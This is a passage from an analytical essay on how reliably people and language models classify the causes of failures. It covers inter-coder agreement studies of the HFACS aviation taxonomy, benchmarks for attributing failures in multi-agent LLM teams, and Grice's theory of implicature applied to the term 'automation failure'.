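The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases to which two coders give the same label. This percentage can be high by luck if the label is very common or very rare. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each applied the label at random, but as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

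Suppose two coders read 100 accident reports and decide whether each accident involved poor supervision. Each applies the label to 80 reports. Both apply it to the same 70 and neither applies it to 10, so they agree on 80. If they had applied the label at random at the same rate, they would both have applied it to 64% of the reports (0.8 × 0.8) and both withheld it from 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Many researchers want at least 0.6, which counts as substantial agreement on a widely used scale from 1977.

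Kappa also depends on how common the label is. If each coder had applied the label to 50 of the 100 reports and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. Two studies with the same percentage agreement can therefore have quite different kappas. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 reports, the 95% confidence interval around 0.38 is roughly 0.13 to 0.62.

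### Sorting causes that someone else has found

The best evidence in favour of HFACS comes from Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. They recruited 125 safety professionals from two-day HFACS workshops and gave them 95 accident causes, five for each category. The researchers had already extracted these causes from accident reports, so participants only had to choose a category for each. Participants did this straight after the training and again two weeks later. Agreement between coders was acceptable overall, and coders agreed slightly more with their own earlier answers than with each other.

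Ergai (2013) gives more detail in the doctoral dissertation behind this study, which has the same title. Coders agreed better on the four levels than on the 19 categories. Five categories fell below the minimum for acceptable reliability: skill-based error, decision error, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violation. The low reliability of the first two is a serious weakness, because they are two of the only three HFACS categories for errors by the people at the controls.

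The captain's response on flight 302 shows why coders might confuse skill-based errors with decision errors. If he trimmed too briefly after the first MCAS activation out of habit, he made a skill-based error, but if he judged that two seconds would be enough, he made a decision error, and the flight recorder cannot show which.

### The American military version

Since 2005 the US Department of Defense has used its own version of HFACS, which changes some categories and divides them into 147 "nanocodes". The category "skill-based errors", for example, has separate nanocodes for a checklist error and a breakdown in visual scan.

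O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, tested it on 123 Navy and Marine Corps aviators who were training as safety officers. After two hours of practice, 58 of them coded a summary of an aeroplane accident and 65 coded a summary of a helicopter accident. O'Connor measured agreement with a statistic related to kappa, which compares the coders' disagreement with the disagreement expected if they had tossed a coin for each code, and set the threshold for agreement at 0.6.

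The aviators mostly agreed about what had not contributed to the accidents. Of the codes that most of them rejected, 72% passed the agreement threshold in the aeroplane case and 88% in the helicopter case. No code that at least half of them selected passed it in either case.

The threshold is demanding, since about 89% of the coders have to give the same answer to reach it. One code for poor command oversight fell just short, although 88% of the coders agreed on it. The results for the aeroplane accident are more worrying. Seven codes were each selected by at least half of the aviators, but none by more than 78%, and the aviators split evenly on whether the crew had ignored a warning.

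O'Connor partly blames overlapping codes. "Complacency", for example, includes reduced attention due to overconfidence, but "overconfidence" is also a separate code. In the helicopter accident, 86% of the aviators selected overconfidence and 80% selected complacency, so at least 66% must have selected both. The overlap may have led them to count one problem twice, which would distort statistics about what causes accidents even if it didn't lower agreement.

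Two later studies found the same pattern. In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system used by trained raters* (O'Connor, Walliser and Philips, 2010), 22 officers coded information from an interview with someone who had been in a dangerous aviation incident. The mean kappa, in a version for more than two coders, was a seemingly good 0.75, but at least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5% of the codes that anyone selected, compared with 84.4% of the codes they rejected.

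Real investigators work in teams, and O'Connor and Walker (2011) measured agreement between teams in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. They divided 204 trainee safety officers into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two accidents. At least half of the groups agreed on an average of 14.6% of the selected codes and 91.0% of the rejected ones. These results give no sign that teamwork solves the problem of low agreement. They do not show that teams do worse than individuals, because the accidents differed from the one in the 2010 study.

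### Critics and defenders

Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers from 2001 to 2014. They concluded that most reported acceptable reliability, and that agreement was better when coders had more training and kept closer to the original framework. (Cohen here is Tara Cohen, not the Cohen who introduced kappa.)

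In a letter to the journal, Bruce Burnham of the US Air Force Safety Center objected that the review listed the three military studies as finding HFACS reliable, although those studies had described agreement on the causal factors as unacceptable (Burnham, 2017). He said that five of the six papers in the review that specifically tested agreement between coders had found HFACS unreliable. He added that in October 2015 the Air Force had stopped coding its less serious ground accidents because the military version was unreliable.

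Shappell replied that each organisation adds nanocodes for its own purposes, that "nanocodes are not HFACS", and that the review had tried to separate the two. Two coders who choose different nanocodes within one category still agree on the category, so low agreement on nanocodes does not discredit the original 19 categories. He thought it imprudent of the military to drop the framework instead of reducing the number of nanocodes. O'Connor had also recommended a reduction, and thought that at least a third of the nanocodes could be removed.

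Shappell's distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Burnham, who had also considered the evidence without the military studies. Of the three tests that remain, two found HFACS unreliable and the third used only two coders. Shappell doesn't address this count directly, but cites problems with the methods of earlier studies and the favourable results from the 125 safety professionals. That study is much larger, but Shappell and Wiegmann co-wrote both it and the review. Independent researchers should repeat it before anyone treats the matter as settled.

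*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011), an earlier independent study, reports a less favourable result from military air traffic control. Air traffic controllers and human factors specialists learned HFACS from a workbook at their own pace, then coded the findings of 14 incident reports. Agreement at the category level was similarly low in both groups, so professional knowledge of human factors was evidently not enough to make coding consistent.

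### Why the results conflict

Coders also disagree when they use other schemes. In *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) tested a set of codes for AcciMap, a method of mapping the causes of an accident across a whole sociotechnical system. The scheme has 14 broad codes, which divide into 107 specific ones. Eleven outdoor activity leaders twice used it to sort a prepared list of factors from four incident reports. Agreement between coders averaged 68.8% on the broad codes and 58.5% on the specific ones the first time, and 73.9% and 64.1% the second time. Goode and colleagues concluded that the scheme was not yet reliable enough.

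| Study | Coders and training | What they coded | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai and colleagues | 125 safety professionals, two-day workshops | 95 causes already extracted | 19 categories | Acceptable overall, low for five categories |
| O'Connor | 123 military aviators, two hours of practice | Accident summaries | 147 nanocodes | Good on most rejected codes, weak on selected ones |
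| O'Connor and colleagues | 22 military officers | Information from an interview | Nanocodes | Mean kappa 0.75, weak on selected codes |
| O'Connor and Walker | 30 groups of trainee safety officers | Evidence from an accident | Nanocodes | Weak on selected codes |
| Olsen | Controllers and specialists, workbook | Findings in 14 incident reports | HFACS categories | Low |
| Goode and colleagues | 11 outdoor activity leaders | Factors already identified in four reports | 14 broad and 107 specific codes | 69–74% broad, 59–64% specific |

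Much of the apparent conflict comes from counting agreement on rejected factors together with agreement on selected ones. O'Connor points out that if weather, technology and medical conditions clearly played no part in an accident, a coder can dismiss 35 nanocodes at once. These easy rejections raise the average agreement, even though they would be obvious without a taxonomy. Agreement on the selected codes is more useful for preventing accidents.

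The number of labels also affects agreement. In the AcciMap study, the same people agreed about ten percentage points less often when they used the specific codes. The effect of altering HFACS is harder to isolate, because the military changed some categories and added the nanocodes at the same time. The longer list alone could have reduced agreement.

Training probably explains part of the difference. O'Connor notes that earlier studies with acceptable agreement had given coders 10 or 16 hours of instruction, while the aviators had two. A small organisation may not be able to spare staff for two days, so if HFACS works only after long training, the favourable results do not apply to many of the people who would use it.

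Shappell also objects to studies in which coders have to identify the causes before classifying them. Doing both gives them more chances to disagree. Suppose that two coders each notice a given cause 80% of the time, independently, and that they choose the same category for 75% of the causes they both notice. They would both report the cause under the same category only 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75). Coders who are given ready-extracted causes skip the first step, but investigators cannot, so the favourable study probably overstates how far investigators would agree.

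However, this cannot be the whole explanation, since the outdoor activity leaders also worked from a prepared list, and the controllers and specialists coded findings attached to each report. The choice of cases may also matter. The 95 causes included exactly five for each category, so someone must have matched causes to categories beforehand and may have left out causes that fitted none. Researchers could test these explanations by training one group of coders, giving half of them full reports and the other half only the causes from those reports, and comparing agreement within each half.

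### Language models as coders

Language models could apply a taxonomy to thousands of reports. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) compared several models' codes with existing HFACS codes for 100 private-flying and other general aviation accidents, using only the ten codes for unsafe acts and preconditions. GPT-5-mini reproduced the full set of codes for 7% of the accidents, and a small Llama model that they had trained for the task did so for 18%. Both models matched at least one existing code in 88% of the accidents.

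Neither figure is a good summary on its own. A model that judged each of the ten codes correctly 84% of the time, independently, would get all ten right in only about 17% of accidents. A model can easily find one correct code by listing several common ones. Ahmadi and colleagues did not test human coders on the same narratives, so the low score for full matches does not show that people would do better. Current models are much stronger than the ones they tested.

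*Accuracy is Not Agreement* (Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) did compare models with people, but on a simpler question. Four experts and several models read 50 police accounts of road crashes and decided whether each crash was related to an intersection. The researchers measured each model's accuracy against the location recorded in a crash database. The most accurate of the five main models matched the database 83% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.41 with the experts. Claude was slightly less accurate, at 79%, but its kappa with the experts was 0.81.

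This seems to show that Claude reads crash reports much as an expert does, but the paper gives the kappa for all four experts as 0.52 in one place and 0.20 in another. If the lower figure is correct, the experts hardly agreed with one another, and it is unclear what a model's close agreement with them means. The experts also matched the database only 49% to 67% of the time. The database may be wrong about some crashes, or the accounts may leave out where the crashes happened, so neither the database nor the experts are a reliable standard for judging Claude's answers.

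### Agreement and correctness

Three of the models in the crash study used a language model called BERT. They gave the same answer as one another in 96% to 98% of cases but agreed less with the experts. Models that share a method can make the same mistakes. A training workshop could likewise lead coders to make the same mistakes, so that they agree without being right, as they would under the invented "pilot error" rule.

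O'Connor tried to check whether the aviators' codes were correct by comparing them with codes that two human factors experts had agreed on for each accident. The experts selected 21 codes for the aeroplane accident and 26 for the helicopter accident. The aviators matched them significantly more often than chance on only six and nine of these, respectively. For example, the experts thought that someone had misread an instrument in the aeroplane accident, but only 15.5% of the aviators selected that code. This suggests that the aviators missed causes, although the experts could also have been wrong. A better test would be to act on the codes, for instance by checking whether training aimed at a common category reduces the number of accidents that coders assign to it.

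Coders also depend on what investigators have written. Suppose one pair of coders classifies the causes of the flight 302 crash from the Ethiopian report and another pair uses the American comments. Only the second pair would have unsafe acts by the crew to code, since the Ethiopian list of causes leaves the crew out. The coders within each pair could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, yet the two pairs would record different causes for the same crash. More training in HFACS would not remove this difference, because it comes from the documents being coded.

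The military results for technology don't show how well the aviators would agree on a case like flight 1951, where they would have to decide whether the altimeter, the autothrottle or the display had contributed. Their average agreement on the eight codes for technological environment was among the highest in the study, at 97% for the aeroplane accident and 99% for the helicopter accident. But most of the aviators rejected all eight codes in both cases, which suggests that technology had little to do with either accident. To measure agreement about automation, researchers would need to give trained coders a set of accidents in which automation clearly played a part, and report agreement separately for the causes the coders selected.

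## AI agent teams: finding which agent failed and at which step

In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents share a task: one might plan, another search the web and a third check the answer. The agents send each other text, and the software can save every message. HFACS coders had only what an investigator chose to write down, but anyone studying a failed agent team can read the saved messages and often restart the run with one of them changed. Most of these failures are ordinary, such as a wrong answer or a program that doesn't work, so nobody has to defend themselves in court. If people still disagree about what failed, lost evidence is a less likely explanation than it is for an air crash.

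### Fourteen kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of failures in agent teams. Annotators read more than 150 traces (complete records of a run) from five systems without fixing categories in advance. They noted whatever went wrong and grouped their notes until further traces added nothing new. The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories. Specification issues include ignoring a requirement or repeating a finished step. Misalignment between agents includes withholding information that another agent needs. Task verification covers missing or poor checks and stopping too early.

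Three annotators then independently marked which failure modes occurred in five traces. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.24. They discussed every disagreement and added, merged, split and removed failure modes until they agreed on all five traces. Their kappa was then 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five.

The paper's headline kappa of 0.88 matches the average of the last two rounds. Including the first round would lower the average to 0.67, but leaving it out is fair because that round tested a draft. The 0.88 measures agreement among three people who had spent about ten hours resolving disagreements over the categories. They were coding new traces, so they had not just memorised the answers, but this doesn't establish that a newcomer with only the written definitions would do as well. O'Connor's aviators, who had two hours of practice with HFACS, are a reason for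 doubt. Kappa was 0.79 on two systems that had played no part in building the taxonomy, which is encouraging for its use on new systems but is little evidence of how well new coders would agree.

Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model to label the remaining traces. It matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, but missed 23% of the failures people had marked. These figures and the model's false-alarm rate imply that a given failure mode was present only about one time in six, so most of the 94% is agreement that a failure mode was absent, as it was with the military codes.

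Later work suggests that broad categories are easier to establish than detailed ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A sample of 50 runs was enough to reveal every broad category, but it took 2,000 to find 99% of the detailed labels. The list of failure modes also depends on how the system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep a private memory. Some of the 14 modes, such as losing the shared conversation history, cannot occur in these systems, and some failures that do occur match none of the 14.

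A label also may not identify the cause of a failure. Step repetition was the most common failure mode in the 2025 study, but *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports it in 71% of one model's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Some repetition may therefore be a normal part of exploring a problem.

### The decisive error

In one run that Cemri and colleagues describe, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had access to instructions to use a phone number as the username, but did not tell the supervisor. The supervisor did not ask for clarification, and the logins kept failing. Either agent could have prevented this, so a developer needs a rule for deciding which one failed.

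*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as decisive if correcting it, while leaving all earlier steps alone, would have turned failure into success. In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ(i,t) is the run after someone corrects agent i's action at step t. The error is decisive when Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

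The definition depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make even a harmless first mistake decisive, because correcting it would also remove every later mistake. *ReCast* (2026) and *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead let the agents continue on their own from the corrected step. This is closer to what a developer could test, but an agent might then make a second, unrelated mistake that also ruins the task. Then there may be no single correction that works, and so no decisive error. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so a restarted team can succeed or fail by chance.

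### Four steps and two possible corrections

Suppose a team has to work out the price of two adult museum tickets this year. The correct answer is €30.

1. The planner asks the searcher for this year's adult price.
2. The searcher opens an old page and reports €12, along with the page's date.
3. The calculator doubles this to €24.
4. The checker, whose job includes confirming that sources are current, approves €24.

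If the searcher had opened the current page, it would have reported €15, and the calculator would have calculated €30. If the checker had noticed the date, it could have looked up the current price and corrected the answer. The calculator did its sum correctly. The searcher's error at step 2 and the checker's error at step 4 are therefore both decisive, and the "earliest" rule attributes the failure to the searcher.

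A developer could rerun the team to confirm that correcting either the searcher's error or the checker's saves the whole task. Because either correction is enough, no rerun could show that the searcher's error was the real cause and the checker's was not. Similarly, either a watchful driver or a better design might have prevented the Key Largo crash. The rule chooses one error as the cause by convention. *ReCast* acknowledges this, describing the root cause as "unique by definition" and adding that the other steps are not necessarily free of errors.

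*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the step at which failure became inevitable. Here that would be the checker's step, because the team could still recover until the checker approved the answer. Cemri and colleagues, by contrast, attribute a failure to its origin, even if a verifier should have caught it. *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each error explains the failure and how strong the evidence is, which could favour either agent here. An automated method that named the searcher could therefore be marked right on one benchmark and wrong on another.

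The "earliest" rule makes most sense when later mistakes follow from the first one. The calculator's €24 was wrong only because of the searcher, so changing the calculator wouldn't help. The checker's lapse was separate, and a better checker might also catch mistakes by other agents, so a developer could reasonably start there regardless of the rule.

The convention can also affect how well a method appears to work. *StepFinder* (2026) presents a method that gives extra weight to early steps. This weighting may help the method find real causes, but it would also help it match labels that favour the earliest error.

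### How far experts agree

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 agent teams in a data set called Who&When. An algorithm had assembled each team for a particular question, except Magentic-One, which people had designed by hand. Three experts divided up the logs and spent about 84 hours in total labeling them. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, so they discussed these until everyone agreed, and then checked one another's work.

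These labels are weaker than the definition suggests. The experts read the logs to estimate what a correction would have done, without rerunning the teams. When several agents made mistakes, the experts had to pick the most severe mistake, which is not always the earliest.

Chen and colleagues report how well experts agreed before any discussion, which is a better guide to how reliable such labels are. On 220 failures, Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. This is respectable, but experts who had the full record and a shared rule still often chose different steps.

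Without a shared rule, experts disagree more. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure, across 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable attributions. For example, one expert may expect the team to search the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with writing code first.

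I think this is true of some of the disagreement, but the percentages probably overstate how much the experts disagreed. An expert who left a step unmarked may have missed an error and might accept it once a colleague points it out. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict expert and a lenient one would differ even if they agreed on the most important mistake.

### Accuracy of automated attribution

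In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could identify which agent failed and at which step. With GPT-4o, showing the model the whole log at once was best for identifying the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, while showing it one step at a time was best for identifying the step, at 14.2%. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and in logs of 93 or more steps the models almost never found the right step.

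Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because there are fewer options. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an average of 3.6 agents per run for the generated teams and 5.7 for Magentic-One, whose runs can last over 100 steps. A model can also name the right agent based on the wrong message. A model that names the right step has also named the right agent, so agent accuracy can't be lower than step accuracy.

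Newer models have narrowed the gap considerably. The table gives results on Who&When for tests in which the model was not given the correct answer to the task. The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also tests a method that maps how the steps influenced one another.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
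|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log at once | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 with influence graphs | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

When models were given the whole log at once, the gap between their accuracy in identifying the agent and the step fell from 38 to 21 percentage points for the generated teams and from 50 to 28 for Magentic-One, nearly all because step accuracy improved. Who&When has been public since 2025, so some newer models may have seen its labels in training, which would exaggerate the improvement.

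Better methods have helped, as have better models. With a specialised method called A2P, the old GPT-4o also finds the right step in 29.3% of the Magentic-One runs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% accuracy for the agent and 50.0% for the step overall, after filtering out irrelevant parts of the log. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on the generated teams, and the best found the right step in 45% of runs. Attempts to find the exact step therefore still succeed only about half the time on short runs and usually fail on long ones, though the newest models may do better.

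Some of the remaining errors come from incomplete records. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not everything it was shown, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs. In the museum example, a log might show that the searcher reported €12 but not whether the page had a date. On Chen and colleagues' own data, adding the missing inputs and system details raised accuracy from 54% to 66% for identifying the agent and from 17% to 30% for identifying the step. Letting the method rerun the team to test possible explanations added only another three percentage points to step accuracy.

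In and colleagues attribute much of the models' apparent weakness to the benchmarks. When they scored models on how well they ranked the steps that experts had marked, all of them did far better than chance. This shows that a model can produce a useful shortlist, but not that it can find the one step that a given rule selects. *MAESTRO* (2026) also reports that models disagree with one another even when they receive identical inputs and definitions of failure.

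### Whether the labels help developers

Cemri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They used the failure modes they had identified to choose changes to ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an extra check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. The underlying model and the user's request stayed the same, so the changes to the team's design probably caused the gains.

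This shows that the repairs worked, but a competent developer might have thought of both without a taxonomy. To find out whether the labels helped, researchers could give the same failed runs to two groups of developers, provide the labels to only one group, and compare how much each group improved the system on new tasks. None of these studies did this. Developers do use the taxonomy to describe failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) uses it to compare the failures of different system designs, and Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with IBM Research to apply it to agents that handle IT incidents.

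Automated attribution may be more useful for a collection of failures than for a single one. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, all three methods were often wrong about individual runs, but each correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures. That could be enough for a developer to know where to start. The developer can then change that agent and rerun the failed tasks, which tests the repair without settling which step was the cause.

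## Grice's theory of conversation as a guide to defining automation failure

A developer can repair a team of agents without deciding which message caused a failure, but someone writing an accident report has to put the cause into words, and readers often infer more than those words literally mean. If an investigator writes that an autothrottle "performed as designed", many readers will conclude that it was not to blame, even though the design itself may have been poor. The philosopher Paul Grice developed the best-known theory of how people reach such conclusions. Chiou refers to him when she argues that researchers can tolerate more than one definition of automation failure.

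### What people say and what they implicate

Near the start of Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), two people discuss a friend who now works in a bank. One asks how he is getting on, and the other answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Literally, the last remark means only that the friend has not been to prison, but it would be pointless unless the speaker meant something more, perhaps that the friend might be tempted to steal.

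Grice calls this further meaning an implicature. In his strict use of "say", what someone says is close to the conventional meaning of their words. Some implicatures also come from conventional meaning. Someone who says that a man is English and "therefore" brave indicates that his bravery follows from his being English, because that is what "therefore" means. The implicature about the friend depends instead on the conversation around the remark, so Grice calls it a conversational implicature.

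His explanation starts from the idea that a conversation is usually a joint effort with some accepted purpose. People expect one another to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage, which Grice calls the cooperative principle. Under it he groups more specific maxims in four categories:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
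- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding ambiguity.

Similar expectations apply outside conversation. A person who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

A speaker can fail to follow a maxim by quietly breaking it, which may mislead the listener, or by openly opting out, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". A speaker may also be unable to follow one maxim without breaking another. In one of Grice's examples, a traveller asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less specific than the traveller needs, presumably because the other person doesn't know the town and would rather be vague than guess.

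A speaker can also break a maxim so obviously that the listener looks for an implied meaning. Grice imagines a teacher whose reference for a philosophy job mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more than this and chose to write, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

To work out an implicature, a listener uses the meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. The listener also assumes that both people have all of this available. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

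1. The speaker has said one thing, *p*.
2. There is no reason to think that the speaker is ignoring the maxims.
3. Saying *p* would fit the maxims only if the speaker also believed something else, *q*.
4. The speaker knows that the listener can see this, and has done nothing to stop the listener from believing *q*.
5. The speaker has therefore implicated *q*.

Listeners usually grasp an implicature without going through these steps, but Grice requires that someone could spell them out.

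A speaker can cancel a conversational implicature. "Some athletes smoke" normally implicates that not all of them do, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* points out, the speaker can add "Indeed, all do" without contradiction. Context can also cancel an implicature. If the employer had asked only about the student's English and attendance, the teacher's short letter would imply nothing about philosophy. Grice lists other features of conversational implicatures, but Bottyan argues that cancellation is the only one that works as a practical test.

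### Chiou's case for several definitions

Chiou brings Grice in through a heading, "A Gricean Grasp of Automation Failure", but does not go through his maxims or derive any implicatures. She argues that readers can often recover the sense a writer intends, so an ambiguous term need not hold research back. Ambiguity can even be useful because it lets people say what they need to in few words.

She gives two examples from her own reading. Skraaning and Jamieson argue for a broader concept of automation failure but use the narrower one throughout their article, and she can still follow them. She also understands "system failure" as covering more than one kind of situation, and does not assume it means a failure of the automation alone.

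Chiou therefore recommends accepting several coexisting definitions. She thinks trying to agree on every way of measuring an abstract concept may be "Sisyphean", or endless. She still wants researchers to look for common ground rather than simply agree to disagree, to keep ambiguity where it serves a purpose, and to trust colleagues to apply a concept faithfully while checking how well they have done so.

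She again makes a comparison with trust in automation. A narrower concept of trust suits tasks in which an operator decides whether to rely on an alarm or advice. In 2021 she and Lee introduced a broader concept for more capable systems in less controlled settings, where it also matters whether people and machines depend on each other's decisions and share values. The two concepts can coexist because they help with different problems.

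This is convincing for researchers who read a whole article. But elsewhere in the same commentary, Chiou asks whether the term "automation failure" might lead reasonable people to think that the automation itself failed. She would have no reason to worry if readers could always recover the intended sense. Her two positions are consistent if the first applies to readers with plenty of context and the second to people who see little more than the label, as some people judging an accident may. Grice's method can help explain where a particular phrase's unwanted suggestion comes from and how a writer could remove it.

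### "The automation performed as designed"

Suppose a reporter asks a manufacturer whether its automation was at fault in a crash, and a spokesperson replies, "The automation performed as designed." Taken literally, this reply doesn't answer the question, because a bad design can cause a crash.

A reporter who assumes that the spokesperson is cooperating will look for a way to make the reply relevant, and it would be relevant if the spokesperson believed that automation is not at fault when it matches its design. The maxim of Quantity supports the same conclusion. If the manufacturer knew that the design was dangerous, a cooperative spokesperson would say so, because the reporter needs to know. The spokesperson can foresee this reasoning and does nothing to stop it, and so implicates that the automation was not at fault.

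A speaker can easily cancel this implicature without contradiction, as in "The autothrottle performed as designed, and the design was unsafe." The Dutch Safety Board took essentially this position on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. Context can also cancel the implicature. If engineers at a design review have already ruled out a broken part, they will take "it performed as designed" to mean that the design is the problem, which is nearly the opposite of what the reporter would infer.

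Grice observes that an implicature usually survives rewording, because it depends more on what the speaker says than on how they say it. "It met its specification" and "it did what its programmers intended" suggest the same conclusion. To prevent that conclusion, a writer has to add something about the design.

Grice's distinction also clarifies what is wrong with some defences of automation, because what a person says can be true even if what they implicate is false. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson criticise designers who cynically draw the automation's boundary so narrowly that they can claim it "hasn't failed", as some could about the 737 MAX. Such a claim is objectionable because it misleads people even when it is literally true, and asking about the sensors and the design exposes this.

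### "Automation failure"

A term on its own is neither true nor false, so "automation failure" can carry an implicature only as part of a full statement. Suppose a safety bulletin describes a crash as "an automation failure", and its author uses the term loosely for any failure of a system that includes automation. The crash might then have resulted from poor training or a badly placed switch.

Readers may reason that an author who wrote "automation failure" could have written "system failure" instead. Almost every airliner has automation, so mentioning it would tell them little unless it identified what went wrong. If training had mattered just as much, a cooperative author would have mentioned that too. Readers who reason this way conclude that the automation itself failed.

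The cancellation test gives a less clear result here. "It was an automation failure, but there was nothing wrong with the automation" will probably sound contradictory to many readers, because "engine failure" means that an engine failed and people will probably read "automation failure" the same way. Anyone who holds the narrow definition would reject the sentence, but someone who holds the broad one could accept it, because automation in perfect working order can still surprise its operator.

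Rewording does help with "automation failure". Chiou often writes of "automation-involved failures", which can cover the same accidents with much less suggestion that the machine was to blame. That suggestion probably comes at least partly from the conventional meaning of "automation failure", since such a small change removes most of it. This is not conclusive, because Grice allows that the manner of expression sometimes creates an implicature. An extra clause about the design is enough to correct "performed as designed", but authors should avoid "automation failure" altogether unless they mean that the automation itself failed.

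Cancellation also can't distinguish an implicature from an ambiguity. Someone can say "There is a large bank on Main Street, and it is made of snow," where the second half clarifies which kind of bank they mean. Likewise, readers who accept that sound automation can be involved in an "automation failure" might be cancelling the suggestion that the automation was faulty, or switching to a second sense of the term.

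### One sense or two

In *Further notes on logic and conversation*, Grice (1978) asked how to tell whether a word has several meanings or one meaning with several implicatures. His advice, quoted in *Implicating* (Bianchi, 2013), was "Senses are not to be multiplied beyond necessity". This adapts Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should not assume more than it needs.

Grice had already reasoned this way in 1975. A person who says that a man went into "a house" normally implicates that it was not the man's own, while a person who says "I broke a finger" normally means one of their own. Grice preferred to give "a" one sense rather than several, and to explain the difference by what a cooperative speaker would have specified.

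This advice favours giving "automation failure" one broad sense that context can narrow. The broad definition cannot be that sense, because it excludes some events that the narrow definition includes, and context cannot narrow a definition to cases it doesn't cover. Suppose pilots know that an autopilot has a software bug, and it gives a wrong command that they expected. The autopilot fails under the narrow definition because its output is wrong, but not under the broad one, because nobody is surprised.

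Chiou's general description of failure as an unmet standard is a better candidate, and the standard depends on the context. Wickens and colleagues use correct output as the standard, while someone who studies automation surprises would use the operator's expectation.

The philosopher Kent Bach has described similar gaps in everyday sentences. "Tom is too young" leaves the listener to work out what Tom is too young for, such as driving a car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, Bach counts such additions as implicit in what the speaker says rather than as implicatures. "The automation failed" likewise leaves the reader to work out which standard the automation failed to meet.

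This would explain why Chiou can follow a writer who moves between narrow and broad uses. It would also explain how Wickens could count one stuck valve as an automation failure but not another, since he may have had two standards in mind. However, it doesn't justify changing the standard when the evidence is unfavourable.

One could also argue that "automation failure" has two senses. Wickens and colleagues denied that the stuck valve was an automation failure at all, which goes further than using the term narrowly. Grice accepts that an implicature can become part of a word's conventional meaning, though he would want special justification for claiming this in a particular case. "Virus" acquired its computing sense in a similar way, starting as a metaphor. Researchers may also have given "automation failure" a second sense through years of switching off decision aids in laboratories.

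Grice's advice is too weak to decide between these accounts. *Modified Occam's razor*, which defends it, concedes that arguments from simplicity are notoriously problematic and bases its defence on how people acquire language. That defence is less relevant to a technical term, which researchers can learn from a written definition. The advice also rules out only unnecessary senses. An experimenter has to decide which events count as failures, and can stipulate a precise definition without claiming that it is the term's ordinary meaning.

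### Naming one cause among many

It is also disputed whether context or meaning determines how people understand the phrase "the cause". In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) proposed that, in the simplest case, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. By this standard, the crash of flight 1951 had many causes, including the false height reading, the autothrottle's response and the crew's late reaction.

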